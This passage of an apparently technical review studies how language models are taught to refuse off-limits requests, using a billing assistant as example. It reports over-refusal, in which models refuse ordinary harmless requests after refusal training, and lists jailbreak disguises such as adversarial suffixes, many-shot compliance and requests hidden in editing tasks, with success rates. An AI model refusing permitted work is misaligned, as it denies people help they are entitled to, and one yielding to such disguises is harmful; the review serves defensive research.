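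With URIAL, Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 across six qualities, against 4.44 for its official fine-tuned version. This result didn't generalise well. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored from 1 to 10. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 6.13 with URIAL and 8.00 after its developer's fine-tuning. The base version of GPT-4 averaged 6.50 with URIAL, against 8.99 for the released model. Much of the gap came from the second turn, for which URIAL had no examples.

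Some of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings, which control how a model picks each token. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. A developer who changes the prompt and the decoding settings together can't tell which change helped.

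Zhao and colleagues also tested the parts of the examples separately. On Llama 3.1 8B, three complete examples scored 6.95, and the answers without their questions scored 6.83. The questions alone scored 4.48, below the 6.25 with no examples. Pairing each question with another question's answer lowered the score to 5.69 with three examples and 2.13 with six. Good answers seem to help mainly by showing the model what a response should look like, but only if they match any questions shown with them.

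The researchers used a greedy search to find better examples. They tried 100 candidates as a fourth example, kept one of the best, and repeated the process for the fifth and sixth. The first addition raised Llama 3.1 8B's first-turn MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61, and the next two raised it only to 7.81. The gain is inflated because the researchers chose the examples by their MT-Bench scores. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which the search did not use, Llama's win rate rose from 7.28% to 8.61% with one added example, while Mistral's fell from 8.22% to 7.53%.

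The comparison with the developers' own fine-tuning was unequal because those models had learned from far more data, so Zhao and colleagues gave both methods the same examples. On the first turn, prompting and fine-tuning performed almost identically on Mistral up to 50 examples. On Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match prompting's best score. Fine-tuning did better on the second turn. The study shows that a few examples can rival light fine-tuning for answering requests, but it did not test safety, so it does not show whether this holds for refusals.

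### Balancing informative answers and refusals

A refusal example has to compete for space with examples of good answers. Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, measured what each candidate contributes by scoring a base model's responses with and without it. For a quality v such as helpfulness or safety, the example's value is

δ(v) = average over test requests of [v(response with the example) − v(response without it)]

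The researchers took ordinary questions from a dialogue dataset and harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, kept the 20 most valuable examples of each kind, and had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in different styles. Longer, friendlier answers with a clear structure worked best for the ordinary questions, but that style made the refusal examples much less effective. In their original wording, the refusal examples raised safety scores by 1.93 points on average, compared with only 0.31 in the friendlier style. Rewriting them to decline first and then offer useful information raised scores by 2.19 points.

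The best set combined two restyled answers with one refusal of this last kind. On Llama 2 7B, replacing one of three informative answers with the refusal raised the safety score from 2.81 to 4.45 and lowered helpfulness only from 4.09 to 3.95. The improvement over URIAL's handwritten examples was much smaller, with the average score across six qualities rising by 0.01 on Llama 2 and 0.10 on Mistral, and falling by 0.03 on OLMo 7B.

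For the billing assistant, these results suggest including an example refusal such as "I can only help with billing, but the careers service at your library may be able to look over a cover letter." But the results come from small base models released in 2023 and early 2024. Most developers now start with models that already follow instructions and often refuse harmful requests, so an example no longer has to teach the model what an assistant is, and is mainly useful for showing where an unusual limit lies.

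### Automatic prompt search

A developer can also leave the wording to a program. Automatic prompt search proposes a prompt, scores it on development data, revises it in the light of its mistakes, and keeps the best version. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a widely used method of this kind. It works as follows:

1. Score the starting prompt on a set of validation requests and put it in a pool.
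2. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on a few training requests.
3. Give a language model the responses, their scores and written comments on what went wrong, and have it rewrite the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same few requests. If it scores higher than the old one, score it on all the validation requests and add it to the pool.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the highest average validation score.

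Suppose the billing assistant refuses to explain why a customer's bill rose after a trip to Spain. The comment might be that roaming charges are part of billing, and the rewriting model could then add a rule about charges from abroad.

In step 2, GEPA favours prompts that achieve the top score on at least one validation request, rather than simply picking the prompt with the best average. One prompt might handle roaming questions well while another is better at declining writing tasks, and keeping both lets the search build on either. In tests on four tasks with the model Qwen3 8B, this rule improved the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the search always revised the current best prompt.

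Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes a model's weights to make its higher-scoring responses more likely. Across six tasks, Qwen3 8B's average score rose from 45.2 to 48.9 with GRPO and to 54.9 with GEPA. GRPO used 24,000 trial runs per task and GEPA about 3,900 on average. GRPO scored higher on competition mathematics, 38.0 to 32.0. The task closest to a behavioural restriction was PUPA, in which a system must use an outside model's help without revealing the user's private information. The PUPA score rose from 80.8 to 91.9 with GEPA and to 86.7 with GRPO. None of the tasks measured refusals. The two methods also had different information, because GEPA learned from written comments while GRPO received only scores.

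The experiments also give some evidence on whether prompts still need demonstrations. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA's instructions alone averaged 65.2, while MIPROv2, an older search method that chooses instructions and demonstrations together, averaged 58.7. The search methods also differed, so this gap doesn't show that demonstrations are useless. Adding demonstrations raised MIPROv2's average slightly, from 57.1 to 58.7, but the effect depended on the task. Demonstrations raised its score on multi-step factual questions from 38.0 to 58.0 and lowered its score on PUPA from 91.9 to 83.4.

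Krishnan and colleagues' method also writes prompts automatically, but its results against DPO varied widely with the judge and the number of pairs used to write the prompt. According to one judge, their prompts beat DPO on all seven datasets. On Anthropic's data about general helpfulness, the same set-up won 58% of comparisons according to that judge but lost 71% according to another. On a dataset about common misconceptions, the win rate was 93% when the prompt came from 20 pairs and 27% when it came from 30.

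An automated search can also fail to improve on its starting prompt. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), the prompt optimizer GEPA returned its five-word starting prompt unchanged in 15 of 21 runs when limited to 250 model calls, but in only 5% of runs when allowed 1,000. A small search that finds no better prompt is therefore weak evidence that prompting can't work.

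The opposite danger is that the prompt fits its development data too closely. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) points out that the method relies on validation scores to predict performance on new requests. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), a GEPA prompt for computer tasks grew from 5 lines to 195, many of them exact file paths and error messages from particular tasks. *p1* (2026) found that GEPA memorised training problems and barely improved on the base model across mixed reasoning tasks. A billing prompt could fail the same way if it listed the recipes and cover letters from the development set without stating the general limit.

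### Searching for fewer errors of both kinds

Prompt search improves whatever the score measures, so the telephone company's development set needs both billing questions and off-topic requests. The score has to penalize refusing a billing question as well as answering an off-topic request.

One test of tool use did include both, requiring a model to call a tool when a suitable one was available and refrain when none was. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) used GEPA to improve the prompt of a second model that reviewed these decisions. Accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.5% when a suitable tool was available and from 87.6% to 90.4% when none was, while the prompt grew from 358 tokens to 1,599. The gains are small, but they show that a more detailed prompt can reduce both kinds of error.

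Researchers have designed prompt searches to balance safety and usefulness in several ways. *Survival of the Safest* (2024) alternates between improving performance and safety, because optimising them separately and then combining the prompts gave unbalanced results. *MAGE* (2026) keeps every prompt that no other prompt beats on accuracy, length and safety taken together. It needed at least five candidates per round, since three were usually too similar for the comparison to be useful. *SafeEvolve* (2026) shows examples of failures and recoveries to the model that rewrites the safety prompt, and instructs it to resist attacks without broad refusals.

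Other methods use a mathematical objective that penalizes both errors. *Sysformer* (2025) trains a small network to adapt the system prompt while the language model stays fixed. One part of the objective makes a preset refusal sentence more likely after harmful requests, and another makes compliance more likely after safe ones.

Dherin and colleagues instead optimise how strongly the instruction affects the model's activations. Let a be the activations at the end of a request when the model reads it without the safety instruction, and a′ the activations when it reads the instruction first. They define the instruction's strength as

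λ = (a′ · a) / ‖a‖²

When the two sets of activations point in nearly the same direction, as they did in practice, a λ of 1 means that the instruction has almost no effect. The search then minimises

E[−λ²] over harmful requests + ρ × E[(1 − λ²)²] over harmless requests

The first term rewards a strong effect on harmful requests, and the second penalises any effect on harmless ones. Raising the weight ρ, which balances the two terms, generally reduces over-refusals but allows more missed refusals. Dherin and colleagues tried 16 values of ρ. They used 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests for the search, another 100 to choose between the results, and a final 100 for testing. On the test pairs, some settings reduced both kinds of error compared with the original instruction.

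One version of the search adjusted the numerical vectors that represent the instruction's tokens, and the resulting prompt no longer corresponded to any words. Another version added a fairly readable English suffix to the original sentence. Both need access to the model's internal activations, so a company that rents a model through a commercial interface would have to use a search like GEPA, which needs only the model's responses.

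## Does retrieving examples for each request help?

Most of the prompts described so far stay the same for every customer. A fixed prompt has room for only a few examples, and most of them will have little to do with any particular request. Retrieval-augmented prompting lets a developer store thousands of examples and show the model only those that resemble the request. Whether this helps depends heavily on what is stored, and some kinds of retrieval make models refuse less.

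### From stored example to answer

The telephone company could set up retrieval as follows:

1. Collect example requests, each with the response the assistant should give.
2. Run each example through an embedding model, which turns text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings end up close together.
3. When a customer sends a request, turn it into a vector with the same embedding model.
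4. Find the k stored examples whose vectors are closest to it.
5. Put those examples in the prompt, along with the company's instruction and the request, and have the language model answer.

If e(x) is the vector for request x and e(z) is the vector for stored example z, a common measure of closeness is the Euclidean distance:

d(x, z) = ‖e(x) − e(z)‖

Suppose a customer asks, "Can you write a letter disputing the roaming charge on my bill?" This is about billing, but it is also a writing task, which the company normally declines. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, but two are enough to show how the search works. In this example, the first number measures how much a text concerns billing, the second measures how much it asks for writing, and the new request is at (0.7, 0.7).

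| Stored request | Stored response | Vector | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help me word a dispute about a double charge | Helps | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.14 |
| Write a complaint to my landlord | Declines | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.54 |
| Why did I pay for roaming in Spain? | Explains | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.63 |
| Write a cover letter for me | Declines | (0.0, 0.9) | 0.73 |
| Give me a recipe for soup | Declines | (0.0, 0.3) | 0.81 |

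With k = 3, the prompt would contain the first three examples. The closest one shows the assistant helping with a very similar letter, so the model would probably help. Without that example, the cover letter would take its place, two of the three examples would be refusals, and the assistant might well turn away a customer with a genuine billing problem. Searching stored examples won't resolve a borderline case that nobody at the company has thought about.

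### Examples to follow and examples to avoid

Halloran's RAG-Pref method searches one store of preferred examples and another of dispreferred examples. The system prompt then tells the model to follow the preferred examples and avoid the dispreferred ones. For the roaming letter, the prompt might include an assistant helping with a billing dispute as behaviour to follow, and an assistant writing a whole cover letter as behaviour to avoid.

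Halloran developed RAG-Pref for assistants that can read and change files through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to tools. The malicious requests are hard to recognise because they sound friendly and contain no alarming words. Halloran used GPT-4o to create 1,150 of them from a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and kept 115 for testing. The other 1,035 went into the training set with 1,035 benign requests for the same tools. Halloran used another 171 benign requests to test for over-refusal.

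The retrieved examples and the DPO pairs both came from the training set. DPO trains a model to make the preferred response in each pair more likely. For a malicious request, the preferred response was a refusal and the dispreferred one was the series of tool calls that would carry out the attack.

A revised paper, *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reports how often five models refused the 115 malicious test requests, averaged over ten responses to each:

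| Model | Neither method | DPO | RAG-Pref | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32% | 45% | 63% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 43% | 95% | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15% | 31% | 28% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14% | 15% | 59% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16% | 18% | 64% | 68% |

Across the five models, the average refusal rate rose from 22% to 30% with DPO, 62% with RAG-Pref and 71% with both. DPO barely changed the refusal rates of the two DeepSeek models, which learned to reason from a larger model's outputs, while retrieval roughly quadrupled them. On its own, SafeDPO, a variant of DPO that also uses labels for safe and unsafe responses, did only slightly better than DPO. Combined with retrieval, it raised Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate to 88%.

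Llama 3.2 1B was the only model in this table that refused more often after DPO than with retrieval, and the difference was small. The 2025 version of the study tested eight models and emphasised the strict rate, which counts a request only if all ten responses are refusals. By that measure, DPO did better than retrieval on two versions each of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 3B. Smaller models may use long prompts less well, but size can't fully explain the results, because Gemma 2 2B gained more from retrieval in both papers. Another training-free method, OPAD, uses written principles to adjust token probabilities as the model answers. It reached 59% on Llama 3.2 1B, twice the rate with retrieval, but did worse than retrieval on the other three untrained models it could run on.

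The strict refusal rate, the share of malicious requests that a model refused in all ten responses, shows how much risk remained. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 23.8% without DPO or retrieval, about 34% after DPO alone and 73.4% with retrieval alone. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, it rose from below 2% to 19.3% with retrieval and 24.8% with both methods. With retrieval, that model's average refusal rate was 64.3%, but it still complied at least once for about four in five malicious requests.

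The averages in the 2025 version are less reliable than these individual figures. Halloran reports that the average strict rate fell from 8.5% before training to 6.7% after DPO, but also reports an average improvement of 87%. Both can be true, because an average of ratios can rise while the average rate falls. But the rates after DPO for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B were about 34% and 23.9%, which would put the average over eight models at about 7.2%, above the reported 6.7%, even if the other six had strict rates of zero. Several of the published strict rates also fit a test set of 109 requests better than one of 115, so a few requests may have dropped out.

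### Why did retrieval add to DPO?

Retrieval and DPO used the same examples, so retrieval gave the DPO-trained models no new information. Halloran suggests that retrieval reminded them of what they had learned in training. Alternatively, DPO may have taught them too little. Halloran tried ten versions of the DPO objective on one model and trained another for up to 90 passes through the data. Neither helped much, but Halloran reports only one learning rate.

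Neither paper tests fixed demonstrations. For each request, RAG-Pref searches for examples, gives them to the model, and instructs it to follow some and avoid others. A prompt with the same few attacks and refusals for every request might have achieved some of the gain, so these results don't show how much the search contributed.

Ordinary retrieval, which has no examples to avoid, did much worse than RAG-Pref. In the 2025 version, its store held only benign requests with helpful responses. RAG-Pref's strict refusal rate was 11.3 times as high on average and 40 times as high for Llama 3.1 8B. The benign examples must therefore have cut Llama's strict rate from 23.8% to about 2%, as might be expected when every example shows an assistant complying. In the 2026 version, which compared average refusal rates and drew its preferred examples from the DPO pairs, RAG-Pref's rate was only 2.8 times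 as high. Ordinary retrieval again made Llama 3.1 8B refuse less than it did without retrieval, and did the same to the DeepSeek model based on Llama.

Halloran also offers a mathematical argument for including examples to avoid. Let X be the request, Y the response, Zʷ the preferred examples and Zˡ the dispreferred ones. Then

I(Y; Zʷ, Zˡ | X) = I(Y; Zʷ | X) + I(Y; Zˡ | X, Zʷ)

Each term measures how much the examples reduce uncertainty about the response, on average. The last term can't be negative, so both kinds of example together provide at least as much information as the preferred ones alone. But a more predictable response isn't necessarily a better one. The inequality would still hold if someone swapped the two stores and told the model to imitate the attacks. When Halloran estimated the last term on general conversation tests, it was only 0.07% to 0.68% of the total.

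The evidence on over-refusal is limited. In the 2025 version, acceptance rates were near-perfect under every method, but Halloran had selected the judge that measured them using those same requests. The 2026 version uses conversation benchmarks instead. On one of these, AlpacaEval 2, retrieval raised the length-adjusted win rate of a DPO-trained Llama 3 8B from 14.5% to 24.8%. However, the retrieved examples came from a general dataset of better and worse answers, so this result is weak evidence of how a store of attacks would affect the response to a harmless request to read a file.

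### A store of refusals

*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares retrieved examples with fixed prompts. Its store of examples starts with 50,000 plainly worded harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. When someone finds a new way to disguise harmful requests, the developer adds examples of it, also with refusals. In the experiments, the store gained 100 examples of each new disguise, and the search usually put the four closest matches in the prompt. The models refused more often, even though the prompt oddly introduces these refusals as examples of what the model should not do.

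Chen and colleagues compared retrieval with two fixed prompts: Self-Reminder, a written safety reminder, and In-Context Defense, an unchanging set of demonstrated refusals. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. On average, this share of disguised harmful requests succeeded:

| Disguise | No defence | Self-Reminder | In-Context Defense | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated suffix | 34.9% | 11.0% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
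| Fifty examples of compliance | 45.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% | 7.4% |
| Automatic rewording (PAIR) | 33.3% | 21.9% | 21.5% | 15.9% |
| Automatic rewording (TAP) | 29.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% | 10.1% |
| Translation | 13.3% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Claimed research setting | 53.4% | 39.5% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Request hidden in an editing task | 58.3% | 30.0% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

Retrieval did best against all seven disguises. For the first four, the store contained only the plainly worded requests, so refusals on a similar subject seem to help even when the store has no examples of the disguise.

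The comparison on the last three disguises favours retrieval, because its store held 100 examples of each and the fixed prompts had none. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues put matching examples directly into the prompt, and four were enough to bring the average success rate below 10%. The search is therefore useful mainly for finding the right examples among tens of thousands. With only 8 to 16 examples of a disguise in the store, it found matching ones almost every time for the research setting and the editing task. It was less accurate for translated requests, partly because the store already contained other multilingual requests.

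Increasing the number of retrieved examples from two to four made little difference. The average success rate for the last two disguises fell from 18.5% to 16.2%, which could easily be noise. For Qwen with four examples, the study reports success rates of both 15% and 21% on the same editing-task disguise, even though the model always chose the most probable token.

Chen and colleagues tested coding, school mathematics and general knowledge, and found little change on average, although Llama's coding score fell from 61.6% to 57.3%. Those questions look nothing like harmful requests, and the paper didn't measure over-refusal on borderline ones. The store contains no answered requests, so if a customer asked the billing assistant about a double charge, the prompt would contain four refusals. The company would need to store examples of both refused and answered requests. Chen and colleagues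 argue that retrieval avoids the expense of repeated fine-tuning, but they did not compare it with a fine-tuned model.

### Adjusting the balance

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give over-refusal more attention in *Retrieval-Augmented Defense*. Their system, RAD, retrieves known attacks and uses them to infer what a user is really asking for and how the request disguises it. Developers can add new attacks to its collection without retraining. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, RAD made attacks based on persuasion or automatic rewording much less effective, while rejecting few benign requests. Developers can also adjust the balance between safety and usefulness, and Yang and colleagues report a robust trade-off across a range of settings.

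With a simple version of such a control, the billing assistant would refuse when the share of retrieved examples labeled as refusals reaches a threshold t. If it retrieves five examples and three are refusals, it refuses at t = 0.5 and answers at t = 0.8. Raising t reduces over-refusals but allows more missed refusals. The company could change t at any time, whereas it would usually have to retrain a fine-tuned model to get a different balance.

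### Time and memory

Retrieval saves training time but adds work to every request. On the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the 2026 version reports 13.3 hours of DPO training, compared with about six seconds to prepare the stores for RAG-Pref. Running the malicious test set then took 1.8 hours with retrieval and 1.4 hours with the DPO-trained model. After about 33 such runs, the time added by retrieval would exceed the training time saved.

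The embedding model can also use a lot of computing resources. Halloran used a small one, but Chen and colleagues used one with 7 billion parameters, about the size of the language models it was protecting. It nearly doubled the memory needed, from 30.3 to 59.5 gigabytes. The time for a general knowledge test rose from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds, with more than half of the increase coming from generating answers with the longer prompts rather than from the search.

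Retrieval also takes staff time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people need to check new examples, because automatically written refusals are sometimes poor. They add that the search may pick the wrong examples for complex or ambiguous requests, which are the ones a billing assistant most needs help with.

### When retrieved documents weaken refusals

Most systems use retrieval to look up facts, such as those in a company's help pages, and this can make a model less safe. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) found this by comparing eleven models with and without retrieval. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) points out that 94.7% of the documents in that study were safe, so dangerous documents could not account for the whole drop in safety.

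To separate the possible causes, Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked five models 346 harmful questions under four conditions. The models received no documents, Wikipedia articles that included the answer, articles on the same topic without the answer, or unrelated articles. They answered this share of the questions correctly:

| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
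| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Some correct answers are harmless because they merely describe historical events, but the rate of answers judged unsafe was also highest for every model when the documents contained the answer, and lowest when they were unrelated. A long prompt alone is therefore not enough to make these models unsafe. The low rate with unrelated documents is only partly reassuring, because the only reason given in many of those refusals was that the documents lacked the information. A model that refuses for that reason may well comply once it has a document that contains the information.

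Articles on the same topic mattered most for Qwen, which gave more unsafe answers with them than with no documents. In one case, it refused a question when it had no documents, but when given related articles, it said they didn't contain the answer and then supplied one from memory.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found a more general effect. They tested eight models on 320 harmful requests paired with 1,405 real web pages. Even pages that warned against the harmful act increased harmful compliance by an average of 25% over no retrieval, and the harmful details came from the models, not the pages. The effect was strongest when the page was relevant to the request. Three of the eight models were also in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's study, but Nawal and colleagues scored responses from 1 to 5 so that partial compliance counted, which may explain some of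 the disagreement. The average harm score was slightly lower when the model fetched the page before it saw the harmful request (2.44) than when it received both together (2.66).

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that retrieval sometimes reduced refusals more than editing a model's weights to remove them. Adding a safety prompt restored some refusals, but most of the agents still refused less than models without retrieval.

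Retrieved text can also cause over-refusal. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) tested harmless questions with different mixes of harmless and harmful documents. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate hardly changed when all the documents were harmless, but it doubled with mixes such as one harmful document between two harmless ones, and climbed steeply as more harmful documents were added. RAG-Pref and Safety Context Retrieval put harmful requests into the prompt on purpose, so a developer who uses either should test it on harmless borderline requests like the roaming letter.

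## How does fine-tuning teach a model to refuse?

Fixed prompts and retrieval both add text to every request. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights instead, so the model can keep to a restriction with a short prompt or none. The simplest form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce chosen responses. For a request x and a target response made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, SFT minimises

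L_SFT = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

As before, p is the probability of each token given the text before it, and θ stands for the weights. The loss is therefore minus the logarithm of the whole response's probability. If the billing assistant gives "I can only help with billing" a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6, and at 50% it is 0.7. At each step, the training program calculates how every weight affects the loss and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it.

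Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same request and minimises

L_DPO = −log σ( β [ log (p(y⁺ | x; θ) / p(y⁺ | x; θ₀)) − log (p(y⁻ | x; θ) / p(y⁻ | x; θ₀)) ] )

The preferred response is y⁺, the rejected one is y⁻, and θ₀ is the weights before DPO began. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly changes from the starting probabilities affect the loss. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is 0.69. If training makes the refusal 20 times as likely and the cover letter a twentieth as likely, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.44. The loss depends only on how the two ratios compare, so it can also fall when both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

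Training items for the billing assistant might look like this:

| Method | Request | Target or preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Can you write a cover letter for me? | I can only help with billing. | None |
| SFT | Why was I charged twice in March? | An explanation of the charge | None |
| DPO | Can you write a cover letter for me? | I can only help with billing. | Dear Hiring Manager, I am writing to apply… |
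| DPO | Why was I charged twice in March? | An explanation of the charge | I can only help with billing. |

Either method can update every weight, but many developers use LoRA to save memory. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two small matrices, B and A, so the model uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, LoRA trains only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the number in W. The telephone company could store B and A separately and use the same underlying model for other products.

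### Requests to answer as well as requests to refuse

If a training set contains only refusals, the model can lower its loss by refusing everything, because the data has no examples of requests it should answer. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five models on harmful Arabic requests paired with refusals, and tested them on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts. After ten training steps of 32 examples each, three of the five refused at least 96% of the harmless prompts.

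The researchers then mixed in ordinary requests with helpful answers, trying three to six proportions per model. For each model, they kept the version with the fewest over-refusals among those that refused at least 90% of harmful prompts. Finally, they applied DPO with 10,000 harmful pairs, which preferred a refusal to a harmful answer, and 10,000 harmless pairs, which preferred a helpful answer to a refusal. Each cell gives the share of harmless prompts refused, then the share of harmful prompts refused:

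| Model | Before training | Refusals only, 10 steps | Refusals and answers | Then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4% / 86.2% | 99.9% / 100% | 16.5% / 92.3% | 16.3% / 88.1% |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8% / 74.7% | 96.0% / 99.9% | 14.0% / 90.0% | Not measured |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6% / 79.6% | 100% / 100% | 22.0% / 92.8% | 31.3% / 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5% / 71.1% | 15.7% / 85.2% | 22.6% / 92.8% | 17.9% / 86.1% |
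| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3% / 69.9% | 18.4% / 92.0% | 18.6% / 92.4% | 13.7% / 89.5% |

For ALLaM and Fanar, the mixture reduced both kinds of error. The other three models refused more harmful prompts but also more harmless ones. The researchers picked each mixture by its score on the test prompts, so these figures slightly overstate how well the mixtures work. Ten steps of training on refusals alone gave Qwen2.5 7B almost the same results as the full mixture, so for that model the answered requests mainly stopped refusals from spreading further. By step 30 of training on refusals alone, it refused 85% of harmless prompts.

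The best proportion of refusals also differed between models. Four of the chosen mixtures contained 5% refusals, but Fanar's contained 20%. The effect of DPO also varied. It made three models refuse fewer requests of every kind, but it made Llama refuse more of every kind, even though half of the pairs taught the models to prefer an answer to an over-refusal.

DPO did better in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa. After SFT followed by DPO, false refusals fell to 11%, close to the rate before any training, and the models still refused every harmful prompt. But the refusals were no more fluent than the untrained model's. SFT alone produced better Hausa, with up to 45% of responses to harmful prompts rated high or medium in quality. This fits their objectives, since SFT directly rewards the wording of a good refusal, while DPO rewards only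 its advantage over a worse response.

Later training on something else can weaken a model's learned refusals. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), models learned to refuse through SFT and were then trained with DPO on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. Their refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 9.1 percentage points on average, or 6.8 points if the last stretch of pretraining had used safety data.

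### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Mixing in answered requests reduces over-refusal but rarely removes it, because training on one request changes the responses to others. Suppose one SFT step makes the refusal r more likely for request x. The step moves the weights by η∇log p(r | x), where η is the learning rate and ∇ lists how much the log-probability depends on each weight. To a first approximation, the log-probability of the same refusal for another request x′ then changes by

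Δ log p(r | x′) ≈ η ∇log p(r | x) · ∇log p(r | x′)

The product is large when the same weights affect whether the model refuses each request. Training the billing assistant to decline to write a letter to a landlord is therefore likely to make it decline to write one disputing a roaming charge too.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, tested this account by measuring a closely related similarity during training. They fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 toxic requests with refusals. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B then resisted more than 90% of toxic requests, and Qwen2.5 1.5B resisted 75%, but the models also refused over 20% of harmless requests that sounded toxic. The similarity between the two kinds of request was high from the start, and fine-tuning barely changed it. On one prompt, which asked how a hurricane forms,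 the smallest model's probability of refusing reached about 10% partway through training.

Lu and colleagues' remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before the refusal training. This stage uses 250 harmless requests that sound toxic and 500 toxic ones to move the model's internal representations of the two groups apart at a middle layer, while the later layers stay fixed. Ordinary SFT on the 21,000 examples follows. Lu and colleagues report less over-refusal with little loss of safety or general ability. Their mathematical argument is weaker than they suggest, because it shows only that the extra stage lowers an upper bound on the similarity, and the similarity need not fall with the bound. They do report that it fell in their experiments. The 250 harmless requests came from XSTest, one of the benchmarks they also used to measure over-refusal, so the results on other benchmarks are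 better evidence.

A second account from March 2026, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026), looks at the wording of the training requests. It points out that most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents also mentions an office, a cabinet and a list of steps. If the model only ever sees those words followed by a refusal, they can become what the paper calls refusal triggers. Xue, Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to remove the harm and keep everything else, so the burglary became a question about retrieving documents from a cabinet legally.

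They fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals someone had previously removed. The training objective weights the two kinds of example:

L = α × (loss on harmful requests with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests with answers)

Before training, the model refused 3.6% of the harmless rewrites. After training on refusals only (α = 1), it refused all of them. With α = 0.2, it still refused 71.4%. When GPT-4o reworded the rewrites to share less with the harmful originals, the model refused 45.4%. The model was therefore most likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled the training data.

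That suggests choosing answered examples that look like the refused ones. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset with just 248 harmless examples made from the triggers:

| Test | Before training | Refusals + general answers | Refusals + matched answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths questions refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
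| Hard OR-Bench requests refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful SORRY-Bench requests not refused | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples caused far fewer over-refusals and somewhat more missed refusals. The researchers state that their method brought refusals of harmless requests below the starting level, but their figures for this model are above it on every test. The comparison with general answers looks unusually harsh. Lu and colleagues used a similar number of Alpaca examples and saw nothing close to a 96% refusal rate on school maths, so how a developer weights the two kinds of example probably matters a great deal. For the billing assistant, this means pairing each declined writing task with a similar one that it should accept, such as a letter disputing a charge.

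In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) investigated why models over-refuse even when the training data includes borderline requests with correct answers. They plotted Llama 2 7B Chat's internal representations in two dimensions and found that harmful requests and harmless but risky-sounding ones were separate at layer 13 but increasingly overlapped in later layers. They also compared gradients, the directions in which individual examples push the weights, and found that harmful examples all pushed in similar directions, so their effects added up.

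For a borderline request x, let the refusal margin be

m = log p(refusal | x) − log p(helpful answer | x)

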